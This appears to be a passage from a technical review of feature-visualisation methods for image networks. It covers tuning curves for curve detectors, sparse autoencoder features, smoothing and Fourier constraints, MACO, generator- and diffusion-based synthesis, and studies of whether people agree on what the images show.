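For each unit, Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values of λ, from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest that still met their 90% threshold for the average response. This requires eleven searches per unit, each producing six images, whereas ordinary activation maximisation runs one search for one image.

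They then scored the units of VGG-19 for tolerance to changes in position and to small distortions. For position, they made a larger texture in which every crop should activate the unit, and compared the unit's response to the crops with its response to the original six images. For distortions, they averaged the six images in pairs and measured how well the unit still responded. Averaging two grids ruins the pattern if their lines fall in different places, but averaging two circles does little harm if their outlines differ only slightly.

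Units that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, most clearly in the fifth to eighth convolutional layers. A complex cell would do well on both, so this result doesn't follow from the definitions alone. Within those four layers, tolerance of position declined with depth. In the early layers of ResNet-50, such tolerance is rare, but units coped well with blends. A viewer who has learned from VGG-19 to ignore a pattern's position would therefore misread images from ResNet-50.

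### Drawing the images by hand

Sets of images still come from a search for strong responses, and they show little about how the unit responds to inputs in between. Neuroscientists often choose a property instead, vary it in steps and record each response. A plot of the response against the property is called a tuning curve.

Researchers can also test a unit with shapes borrowed from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes the responses of single units to 362 shapes that neurophysiologists had already used to study the brain, so the shapes were not designed to suit a theory about the network.

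*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest study of this kind. It examines ten channels in mixed3b whose feature-visualisation images all contain a curve. The researchers proposed that each channel responds to curves at its own preferred angle, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour or brightness. They used a program to draw curves with different angles and curvatures, and recorded the channels' responses. The best drawings raised a channel's response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. When the researchers rotated a curve, one channel's response fell as another's rose.

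This test could have shown that the proposal was wrong. If a channel detects curves at a certain angle, its response must weaken when the curve is rotated but not when the curve is recoloured. Neither prediction follows from saying only that an image "shows a curve".

The researchers also used the drawings to test a rival explanation, that the channels respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. They drew corners made of two straight lines and gradually rounded them. A corner produced some response when one of its lines had the right direction, but the response grew as the corner became rounder. Edge direction therefore explains some of the response, but it does not explain the preference for curves.

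Some results did not fit the simple explanation. A barely visible change to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations. Curve detectors in the two preceding layers also responded weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which gradient ascent would be unlikely to reveal.

To make a tuning curve, a researcher has to know which property to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) points out that Cammarata and colleagues identified the angle of the curve by hand. Feature-visualisation images can suggest properties that nobody would have thought of. In the images for the curve detectors, for example, short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The researchers found the same effect in other networks, and they list several possible explanations without settling on one.

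The method is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors, but they spent months. They add that they understood the basics at first glance, and that an image and dataset examples usually reveal a unit's main function. That is easier to believe of curves, which have a name and are simple to draw, than of the many early units whose features are unnamed and hard to draw.

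### Changing what counts as a unit

If a channel mixes several patterns, describing it better won't separate them. A sparse autoencoder provides different units to study. Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers of Inception V1, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. One neuron in mixed3b responded to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle.

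Gorton checked the features more thoroughly than most researchers check channels. She looked at photographs from ten levels of response, from weakest to strongest, and tested the new curve features on drawn curves. Tuning curves as well as images therefore support the claim that these features fill gaps between the known curve detectors.

In her examples, the features are easier to interpret than the most closely related neurons, but it would take an experiment with other people to show that this is generally true. There are also far more features than neurons to look at. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a later study of the same network, recommends automating interpretation and displaying all the features at once.

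An autoencoder can also miss features. In mixed3a and mixed3b, filters of different sizes run in separate parallel branches. To save computation, Gorton trained on only one branch in each layer, assuming a feature would normally stay within a branch. When she later trained on the whole of mixed3b, even the features most concentrated in the chosen branch had only about 80% of their weight there. The first experiment would have missed features spread over several branches.

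Autoencoders may split some properties into too many features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, which stood in for any property that varies continuously and returns to its start, such as the angle of a curve. With 4, 8 or 24 features available, each feature covered its own arc of the circle.

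Suppose, for simplicity, that the circle has a radius of 1 and that only one feature can be active at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, some points lie 45° from the nearest one, and the part of the point that this direction fails to capture has a length of sin 45°, or about 0.71. With 24 directions, the largest angle is 7.5° and the error is 0.13. Training rewards the smaller error, so the autoencoder may use its features to divide a common property ever more finely and miss rarer ones. This did not happen when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and the researchers could not tell which case is closer to real networks.

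For the curve detectors, at least, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) gives evidence of slicing. Sparse autoencoder features fill most of the gaps between the neurons' preferred angles, but each feature covers only its own range. The study's method uses blocks, which are groups of directions that become active together, and a single block covered curves at every angle. The missing curve detectors that Gorton found may therefore be slices of one continuous feature.

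An image for one slice would still be accurate, but a viewer could not tell from it that the slice was part of something larger. Showing a whole block would take a series of images in which the curve gradually turns, because the block's activity also encodes the curve's angle.

### Where judgement comes in

All of these methods depend on choices the researcher makes. Cadena and colleagues chose both the 90% threshold and the weight of the natural-image model after looking at the images. A lower threshold would have allowed more varied images and made the units seem more tolerant. With sparse autoencoders, the researcher chooses the number of features and the strength of the pressure to use few of them. These choices can matter a lot; for example, the double-curve feature weakened as Gorton increased the pressure.

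Studying even the curve detectors required a person to decide what counts as a curve. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one of the channels responded to them. Photographs he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's average response. For many of the other photographs, he and his colleagues multiplied the activity of the layer below by the channel's weights to show exactly what contributed to the response, and made images of the result. These images often revealed faint curves that he had missed, partly because looking at so many curves had given him afterimages. It is plausible that the channel was responding to these faint curves, but by then the researchers knew which photographs had activated it, so this check was not blind.

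Unit 406 of mixed4a, the next layer, was harder to classify. On drawn curves, it behaves like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, but describe this as a judgement call.

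## What is lost when the images are made to look natural?

Making the images also involves judgement. Almost every published feature-visualisation image depends on a constraint that somebody chose to keep it from turning into noise. The constraint makes the image more plausible, meaning closer to natural images, but it can also make the image less faithful, showing less of what the unit responds to and more of what the constraint favours. How much faithfulness is lost depends partly on where the noise comes from.

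### Where the noise comes from

Strided convolutions and pooling cause some of the noise, even in an untrained network. The jump in fine detail that *Saliency strikes back* found at each max-pooling step also appears in ResNet-50 when its weights are still random. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in the same network, a convolution whose filter covers a single position and moves two positions at a time. This convolution uses only one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient through it.

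The number of pixels also matters, because many faint changes can add up to a large response. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a unit's response is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.01 or -0.01, in no visible order. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the response raises it by about 15, and the change is too faint to notice. A bold pattern that changes 1,000 of the values from 0 to 1 adds at most 10. Nothing in gradient ascent favours the bold pattern. Images of this sort are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny alterations that cause a network to misclassify them.

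A third possibility is that the network relies on fine patterns that people cannot read. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) suggest this as a reason why images from standard classifiers are hard to make out. Their main text instead shows images from adversarially trained networks, which have learned to classify photographs correctly despite small changes designed to fool them. These networks tend to give clearer images. Pooling and strides can't explain the difference, because they are the same in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as in a standard one. But the clearer images describe a different, less accurate network, which classified 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 74% for the standard version.

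Removing fine patterns loses little if they are a by-product of pooling, but if the network uses them, a constraint that removes them hides part of what the unit responds to. *Saliency strikes back* includes a relevant test. The researchers used the gradient to predict how a network's output would change after a small change to the image, and found that deleting the gradient's finest detail hardly increased the error. Most of the fine detail therefore seems to matter little to a classifier's output on ordinary photographs. However, the test did not cover individual early units, some of which respond mainly to fine detail.

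### Penalties on fine detail

*Feature Visualization* orders the constraints from weakest to strongest. The range runs from no constraint, where the images resemble adversarial examples, to picking real photographs, which gives dataset examples. In between, from weaker to stronger, are penalties on fine detail, random transformations and learned models of natural images. Stronger constraints give more realistic images but also a greater risk that an image will contain things that merely accompany what the unit responds to. More recent methods fit into the same range. The method of Görgün and colleagues, which matches the internal statistics of real photographs, is towards the strong end.

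The most common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. With a penalty R(x), each step of the search follows two gradients:

`x ← x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x - ε₂ · ∂R/∂x`

where ε₁ and ε₂ set how much the response and the penalty count. Flovik still used total variation in 2025, along with a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations.

A calculation with a few pixels shows what this can cost an early unit. Take the line detector (-1, 2, -1) again, keep the pixels between 0 and 1, and subtract k times the summed differences between neighbours. The best image, (0, 1, 0), has a response of 2 and two differences of 1, so its score is

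`2 - 2k`

A blank image scores 0, so the line is the best image only while k is below 1. Above that, the search returns a blank patch. Lowering the line's contrast does not change this, because the response and the penalty shrink in proportion.

Now take an edge detector with weights (-1, -1, 1, 1). Its best image, (0, 0, 1, 1), also has a response of 2, but the brightness changes only once, so the score is

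`2 - k`

and the edge survives until k reaches 2. With k at 1.5, the edge detector gets a perfect image and the line detector gets a blank one, although each unit responds equally strongly to its own best image. Someone who saw only these two pictures might conclude that the line detector was a dead unit.

Some researchers instead blur the image at every step. A mild blur might replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A row that alternates between 0 and 1 then becomes 0.5 everywhere, so a single blur removes the finest stripes. An edge such as (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1), which is softer but still recognisable. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that all these penalties discourage real edges along with noise. They found that a bilateral filter, which blurs an image while preserving its edges, works slightly better.

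The right amount of smoothing can differ even between units in the same layer. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested several strengths of each constraint on one layer of Stable Diffusion. Mild smoothing improved the images for raw channels, but sparse autoencoder features were "hypersensitive to smoothing" and their images looked best without any. They judged the images by eye and compared only a few channels and features, so the result does not establish a general rule.

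The two researchers also tried a bare version of their method on early convolutional layers. The images were clear, with geometric patterns and colours like those in the early layers of Inception V1. They attribute this to the short path the gradient travels. Early units therefore need smoothing the least, and the calculation above suggests that it could remove the most detail from their images. A researcher who uses the same smoothing setting for every layer may get attractive images for the late layers but lose fine features in the early ones.

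### Random transformations

Another way to suppress noise is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes keep growing. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, then rescaling by up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and further shifts of up to 8 pixels. A 5-degree rotation moves a point that is 30 pixels from the centre by about 2.6 pixels, which is enough to misalign a one-pixel grid with the network's own grid but barely alters an eye 40 pixels wide.

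When a neuron has a small receptive field, random shifts produce an image for a group of neighbouring neurons rather than for that neuron alone. In a layer whose filters move one pixel at a time, a neuron responds to an image shifted by one pixel as its neighbour would respond to the unshifted image.

If the search shifts the image at random by -1, 0 or 1 pixel, a single line detector responds to one line, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with 0, 2 and 0, an average of 0.67. Two lines, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), give 2, 0 and 2, an average of 1.33. The search therefore produces two lines for a neuron that depends on only three pixels, and a viewer might wrongly think that the neuron detects pairs of lines. With shifts of up to 16 pixels, the lines would fill a patch many times wider than the receptive field. The result would be much like a channel image and would no longer show where in its receptive field the neuron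 needs the line to be.

Transformations can also bring out something real. One of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's sparse autoencoder features first produced a muddy texture that looked like a crowd. With stronger transformations, it produced a clean, cable-like structure, and cables also appeared in the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the constraint helped the search escape a poor local maximum. This is plausible, and the match with the dataset examples supports it. But if researchers keep adjusting a constraint until the image matches the dataset examples, they can no longer use the image as independent evidence of what those examples have in common.

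### Changing the route of the search

Penalties and transformations change which image counts as best. In principle, a Fourier parameterisation changes only how the search approaches the best image.

Any image is a sum of striped patterns of many widths and directions. Each pattern has a magnitude (how strong its stripes are) and a phase (where the bright bars fall). In a Fourier parameterisation, the computer adjusts the numbers that describe these patterns instead of the pixels. It first rescales these numbers so that a single step changes broad patterns more than fine ones. Olah and colleagues do something similar for colour, because the three colour values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

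Fine detail will still form if the gradient keeps pushing for it, but more slowly. Researchers stop the search after a fixed number of steps, so the slowest patterns may not have appeared by then. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not finished. But the method reduced fine patterns even when they switched off all other constraints, which suggests that it also acts as a constraint.

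Szokalski and Modrzejewski used a related technique that weakens the fine patterns in the gradient at every step. Most of their images improved or stayed about the same, but the image for one channel lost colour detail and looked washed out. The technique can therefore also remove something a channel responds to.

### Fixing the amount of fine detail

These methods worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the older Fourier method to all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the resulting images had far more energy in their fine patterns than photographs do, which the researchers had not seen in older networks such as VGG.

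Their own method, MACO, adjusts only the phases:

1. Measure the magnitude of every striped pattern in a large set of photographs, and average each one over the set to get r.
2. Start with a random phase φ for every pattern.
3. Combine the magnitudes and phases into an image, `x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))`, where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the patterns together.
4. Crop the image at random, add a little noise, and compute how the unit's response would change with each phase.
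5. Adjust the phases, leave r as it is, and return to step 3.

The choice of phase comes from experiments on human vision, which indicate that people recognise objects mainly by the phases in an image. For instance, an edge appears where the bright bars of many patterns line up. Fixing the magnitudes removes the excess fine detail without having to choose a penalty strength.

MACO also rules out some images that might best show what an early unit detects. A row of pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 contains the finest possible stripes, which vary by 0.5 above and below mid-grey, and the line detector's average response to it is 1. If photographs contain such stripes at only a tenth of this strength, the strongest stripes MACO could produce would alternate between 0.45 and 0.55, for an average response of 0.1. Changing the phase would swap the dark and bright pixels but could not make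 the stripes any stronger. The image would also have to contain broad patterns at their full natural strength, although the line detector hardly responds to them, so the stripes would appear as a faint texture over large, soft shapes.

Fel and colleagues partly address this problem by recording which parts of the image had the largest gradients during the search and making the rest transparent. This hides unimportant regions, but it cannot separate fine stripes from a broad shape in the same place.

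Their experiments also show that natural-looking images produce a much weaker response than the strongest images the search can find. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO reached an average class score of about 5.1. When the researchers stopped cropping the image, the score rose to 8.2, and when they also stopped adding noise, it rose to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs on the study's measures. The older Fourier method's score rose from 3.2 to 12.4 when they removed its transformations.

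Some classifiers rely on spurious features, cues that accompany a class in the training data without belonging to it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the magnitudes of natural images to reveal these features. Such an image would score worse on the study's own measures but be more informative. This matters in safety work because a spurious feature is often the fault an investigator is looking for.

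### Learned image generators

A learned generator constrains the image more strongly than fixed magnitudes do. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this approach in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity they produce in a late layer of a classifier called CaffeNet. During training, a second network learned to distinguish these reconstructions from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realism.

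To visualise a unit, the computer passes the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator. It changes only the code:

`h ← h + ε · ∂a(G(h))/∂h`

where h is the code and G(h) is the image that the generator makes from it. The researchers also kept each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs. The search can then return only images that the generator is able to draw.

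Many of the results looked almost real, and they often showed one whole object. The researchers concluded that classifiers learn the overall shape of objects, which the images of scattered bell pepper pieces had left in doubt. But a generator trained on photographs also learns the shapes of whole objects, so they checked which network the shape came from.

One test used three new classifiers, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The first classifier's altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, the second's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The images generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator had not been trained on altered photographs, so these properties must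 have come from the classifiers.

This is good evidence that a strong constraint does not make everything look natural, but it is weaker evidence about details that don't affect a unit's response. Each of the new classifiers had to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones, so its units were sensitive to the alteration. Suppose a unit responds equally to whole dogs and cut-up dogs. The search then has no basis for choosing between them, and the generator will probably produce a whole dog because that is what it learned to produce. A viewer would wrongly infer that the dog must be whole for the unit to respond.

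The same problem affects the argument that synthesis separates what activates a unit from what usually appears alongside it. The researchers argue that if a synthetic image for a lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the grass matters. That would be reasonable if the search could leave the grass out as easily as put it in, but a generator that has mostly seen lawn mowers on grass may add the grass by itself. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues accept that with a powerful constraint it is unclear whether something in the image comes from the constraint, the network or both.

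An object missing from such an image can be more informative than one that appears in it. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. A generator trained on photographs should have tended to include a bird, so the bird's absence suggested that the captioning network did not need one to produce the sentence. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

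Images from the learned generator became worse as the classifier's design moved further from CaffeNet, so a poor image for another network may reflect a mismatch with the generator. The generator also produced poor faces of people and animals for hidden units. The researchers chose their settings by image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

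### The nearest distribution to natural images

Zhou and colleagues give a formal account of the conflict between plausibility and response. They look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the unit's response to it. Among all distributions q whose average response reaches a required level, they choose the one closest to p. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

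`KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))`

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

`q(x) = p(x) · exp(b·s(x)) / Z`

Here b depends on the required average response, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every natural image still has some probability, but images with a strong response become more likely and the rest become less likely.

Suppose that 10% of natural images are striped and produce a response of 2, while the others produce 0. With b = 1, the striped images have a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the others, so they make up 45% of q. With b = 2, their weight is 5.46 and their share is 86%. The divergence from natural images grows from 0.41 to 1.58 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). It would be 2.30 nats if q contained only striped images.

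With a perfect model of natural images, the formula multiplies the frequencies of any two images with the same response by the same factor, so their relative frequency does not change. If a unit responds only to stripes, and 80% of striped natural images show zebras, then 80% of the striped images in q will also show zebras, whatever the value of b. These synthetic images therefore have the same ambiguity as the example of the bird on the branch.

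Zhou and colleagues compare their formula with a hard threshold, which keeps natural images above a set response and discards the rest. Choosing dataset examples works in roughly this way. In a hypothetical dataset, 1% of images have bold stripes and produce a response of 3, 9% have faint stripes and produce a response of 1, and the rest produce 0. With a threshold just below 1, nine out of ten selected images have faint stripes. With a threshold just above 1, only the images with bold stripes remain. The researchers object to this instability and to the way a threshold favours images that only just pass.

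In the example, the lower threshold gives an average response of 1.2 at a distance of 2.30 nats from natural images. The formula reaches the same average with b = 1.39 at a distance of only 1.02 nats. Zhou and colleagues count this as a gain in interpretability, because the images stay closer to what people are used to seeing. But 47% of the images in this q have no stripes. Only the average response has to meet the requirement, so a few images that activate the unit strongly can make up for many that do not activate it. A larger b reduces the problem but moves q further from natural images.

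Their account also helps explain why a single optimised image can look odd even under a sensible constraint. Maximising s(x) - λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) - λR(x)). The most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose 100 pixels vary independently around mid-grey, each following the same bell curve. The most probable image is a uniform grey, yet fewer than one image in a million lies within half the typical distance from it. A single best image can therefore be much smoother than images that are typical under the same constraint.

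### Sampling with a diffusion model

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in its place. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, their method estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the gradient of the unit's response to that estimate, and moves the unfinished image slightly in the direction that raises the response. The resulting images are only approximate samples from q, because exact sampling would require a correction that is generally impossible to compute.

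DiffExplainer and DEXTER, two rival methods from 2025, search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that activate the unit. A prompt can describe a class such as "candle" reasonably well, but it is less suited to features that have no name. Zhou and colleagues prove that restricting the search to prompts can never bring the images closer to natural ones at a given average response, and will usually leave them further away. In their test of one feature, DEXTER, which searches for actual words, reached a response of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer did much better than DEXTER. It adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model, so it is not limited to existing words.

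The same study shows that a second source of guidance can greatly change an image while barely changing the response. The researchers steered one feature's images more and more strongly towards a written description of a great white shark. The match with the description rose from 4 to 41 on their scale, and the content of the images changed markedly, but the feature's response stayed between 16 and 18. The last image looks natural and produces a strong response, but a viewer who saw only that image could be badly misled about the feature.

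The strength of the guidance also matters. For another feature, images with a moderate response showed green surfaces and line markings, like those of a tennis court. Images with higher responses consistently contained a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against relying on extreme responses, which would have revealed the ball but not the court.

### Do people find these images clearer?

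The two older methods in Zhou and colleagues' rater study were MACO and DiffExplainer. The researchers chose the 100 features at random from one layer of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Raters scored the images from 1 to 4 without knowing which method had made them. The researchers had tuned the methods to reach similar responses, so a weaker response does not explain the difference in scores.

| Raters | MACO | DiffExplainer | Zhou and colleagues' method |
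|---|---|---|---|
| Four people (average) | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters preferred the new method, but by very different amounts. One gave it an average of 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The individual scores for the four people average 2.88 and 2.02, but the study reports 2.92 and 1.92 and does not explain the discrepancy. With so few people, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the researchers call the study a pilot.

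It is also unclear which method the new one was compared with. The appendix gives MACO's full name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a search that adjusts pixels directly, but the method of Fel and colleagues adjusts phases and keeps the magnitudes fixed. If the appendix's description is accurate, the raters compared the new images with images from an older kind of method, and the study does not show that using a diffusion model gives clearer images than keeping the magnitudes fixed.

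The raters had to recognise and describe a concept that the images shared. A generator that favours familiar scenes can make this easier whether or not the familiar part matters to the feature. The zebra images in the earlier example would probably have scored highly and been described as "zebras", even if the unit responded only to stripes. Testing for such errors requires checking how the unit responds to other images.

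The features came from an intermediate layer, so the ratings do not show how well the method works for early units. The researchers also tested an earlier and a later layer, but only with automatic measures of image quality. When they replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, average image quality fell on both measures they used. They acknowledge that even a broad model of natural images can favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses. The line detector responds most strongly to a row of alternating dark and bright pixels, which a model of natural photographs would treat as extremely unlikely.

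## Do people agree on what an image shows?

A researcher chooses the constraints used to make a feature-visualisation image and decides when the result looks good enough, and a viewer then decides what it shows. Studies of agreement usually test only the viewer's judgement. If five people independently call an image "dogs", they probably did not imagine the dogs, but the dogs may still have come from the researcher's settings rather than from the unit being visualised.

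### Naming objects in 3,299 panels

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked people to name what they saw in synthetic images for units of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The study covered the last convolutional layer (conv5), the layer after it (fc6) and the output layer, which has one unit for each of 1,000 classes.

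For each unit, the researchers made 100 images with a learned generator at its default settings and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 channels of conv5, 2,048 units of fc6 (half the layer) and 995 output units. Five or six people judged each panel.

Participants said whether the images in a panel had an object, an animal or a place in common. Those who answered "yes" then named what the images shared in simple terms, such as "fish" instead of "goldfish". During training, participants also saw panels whose images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, and learned to answer "no" to those.

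| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Overlap of names among raters | Overlap with the class of the top photograph | Overlap with the class with the highest average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The last three columns cover only the units for which at least 80% of raters said "yes". Conv5 had only 11 such units, so the figures for that layer are rough.

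Nearly four in five answers for conv5 units were "no", so raters mostly agreed that there was no object to name. The 4.3% therefore does not show that people disagreed about the other units in that layer. Even if raters had answered at random, each with a 21.7% chance of saying "yes", two of them would have given the same answer 66% of the time. For output units, the corresponding figure is 59%.

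The 59.3% for output units is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If every output unit had the same 71.2% chance of a "yes" from each rater, about 53% would have passed the 80% threshold anyway. The names are much better evidence, because people answering at random would not name the same object. In conv5, fewer than 1% of units would have passed by chance, so a few probably do produce images that look like objects.

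The researchers decided which names matched by reading them, and they were fairly generous. They counted "beer", "glass" and "drink" as the same answer, and did the same with "green peppers" and "apples" for a unit in layer fc6. They say that most answers needed far less interpretation than these, but a stricter rule would have lowered the overlap.

Viewers can also agree on a name that describes the unit poorly. For one conv5 unit, every rater saw an object and the agreed name was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor". None of the names for conv5 units matched the class with the highest average response, while about a third matched the top photograph. This makes sense because activation maximisation searches for extreme responses, while the average includes weak ones.

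Gale and colleagues concluded from other measures that none of AlexNet's hidden units should be called an object detector. In their best-known example, a unit in fc6, 98% of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most showed monarch butterflies. But at the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something else. Monarchs made up only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs, so even if a detector caught every monarch and wrongly responded to just 1% of the rest, about 85% of its responses would be wrong. A better argument against calling the unit a monarch detector is that 72 monarch photographs did not activate it at all.

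### What the question left out

The study measured whether people can name an object, which is only one way of reading an image. A unit whose images all showed clear stripes should therefore have received a "no" from every rater. Most units in early layers would probably have failed for this reason, but the study didn't include any.

The learned generator also affects the result, though it is hard to say in which direction. It tends to produce realistic pictures, which should make objects easier to recognise. But a generator trained on photographs of objects may be bad at drawing plain textures and could turn them into odd-looking objects. Blything (2020), in *Human interpretation of activation maximization images*, made the experiment public, so others could repeat it with a question that allows for colours and textures.

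*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did allow such answers, but it used patches of real photographs. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images with the relevant patches highlighted and judged whether a short phrase described most of them. The phrases came from an earlier study in which people described the same units. A second group then judged the phrases that the first group accepted.

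| Layer | Units with an accepted phrase | Accepted phrases that the second group also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% |

Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on shapes and textures. The level of agreement for conv5 supports this, but agreement did not rise steadily with depth. It was about as high for the first layer as for the third and fourth.

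People accepted a description for 76% of units in one study and consistently saw an object for 4.3% in the other, although the units came from the same layer of the same network design. The networks had learned different tasks, and the studies differed in the kind of image, the range of allowed answers and whether raters had to come up with the words themselves. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the synthetic images.

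Giving people a label to judge probably affects their answers a good deal. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a program that chooses labels for units, and a test in which people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each label. The average was 3.57, but labels picked at random still scored 2.61. In both networks tested, the first convolutional layer had the highest average (3.83 and 3.90) and the second-to-last group of layers had the lowest (3.33 and 3.38). This is evidence against the idea that early units are the hardest to describe, although the differences are small and the test concerned labels for units, not synthetic images.

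A single accepted description can also hide disagreement among the raters. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same research, three raters described each unit and said how confident they were. The researchers used the most common description when the raters agreed, and the most confident rater's description when they didn't.

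People also use different kinds of words for early and late layers. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people each wrote a sentence about the highlighted regions of a neuron's dataset examples. For image classifiers, they used more adjectives to describe neurons in early layers and more nouns for those in later layers. A question that accepts only an object's name therefore excludes much of what people would naturally write about a neuron in an early layer.

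### Ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of raters who give the same label. As the "yes" and "no" answers for AlexNet show, this share can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Statisticians correct for this with a coefficient called kappa:

`κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)`

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose pairs of raters agreed 75% of the time in both conv5 and the output layer. With chance levels of 66% for conv5 and 59% for the output layer, kappa would be 0.26 and 0.39 respectively, even though the raw agreement is the same.

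When people rate images, researchers can measure how much the scores for the same image vary. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people differed greatly in how intuitive they found synthetic images. A wide spread can mean that people see different things or that some are stricter than others. Two raters whose scores always differ by one point still agree completely on which images are clearer. Strictness alone can't explain the ratings in the 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, because three of the four people rated MACO's images above DiffExplainer's and the fourth rated them far below.

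Free descriptions avoid having to supply the words, but they are harder to compare. One option is to use a text-embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and agreement about a unit is the average over all pairs:

`agreement = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j`

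where eᵢ is the list for the i-th description. Suppose three people describe an image as "stripes", "striped cloth" and "a zebra", and the three similarities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.57. Three descriptions that are all moderately alike could have the same average, so the number does not reveal whether one person saw something different.

Some evidence suggests that these similarities match what people mean by "similar". In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people compared two pairs of descriptions and chose the pair that was closer in meaning. The more the two pairs differed in embedding similarity, the more likely people were to choose the pair that the model also scored as closer. That result was for one embedding model, Ada, and the studies of image features use other models, so the result supports the general approach more than any particular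 score.

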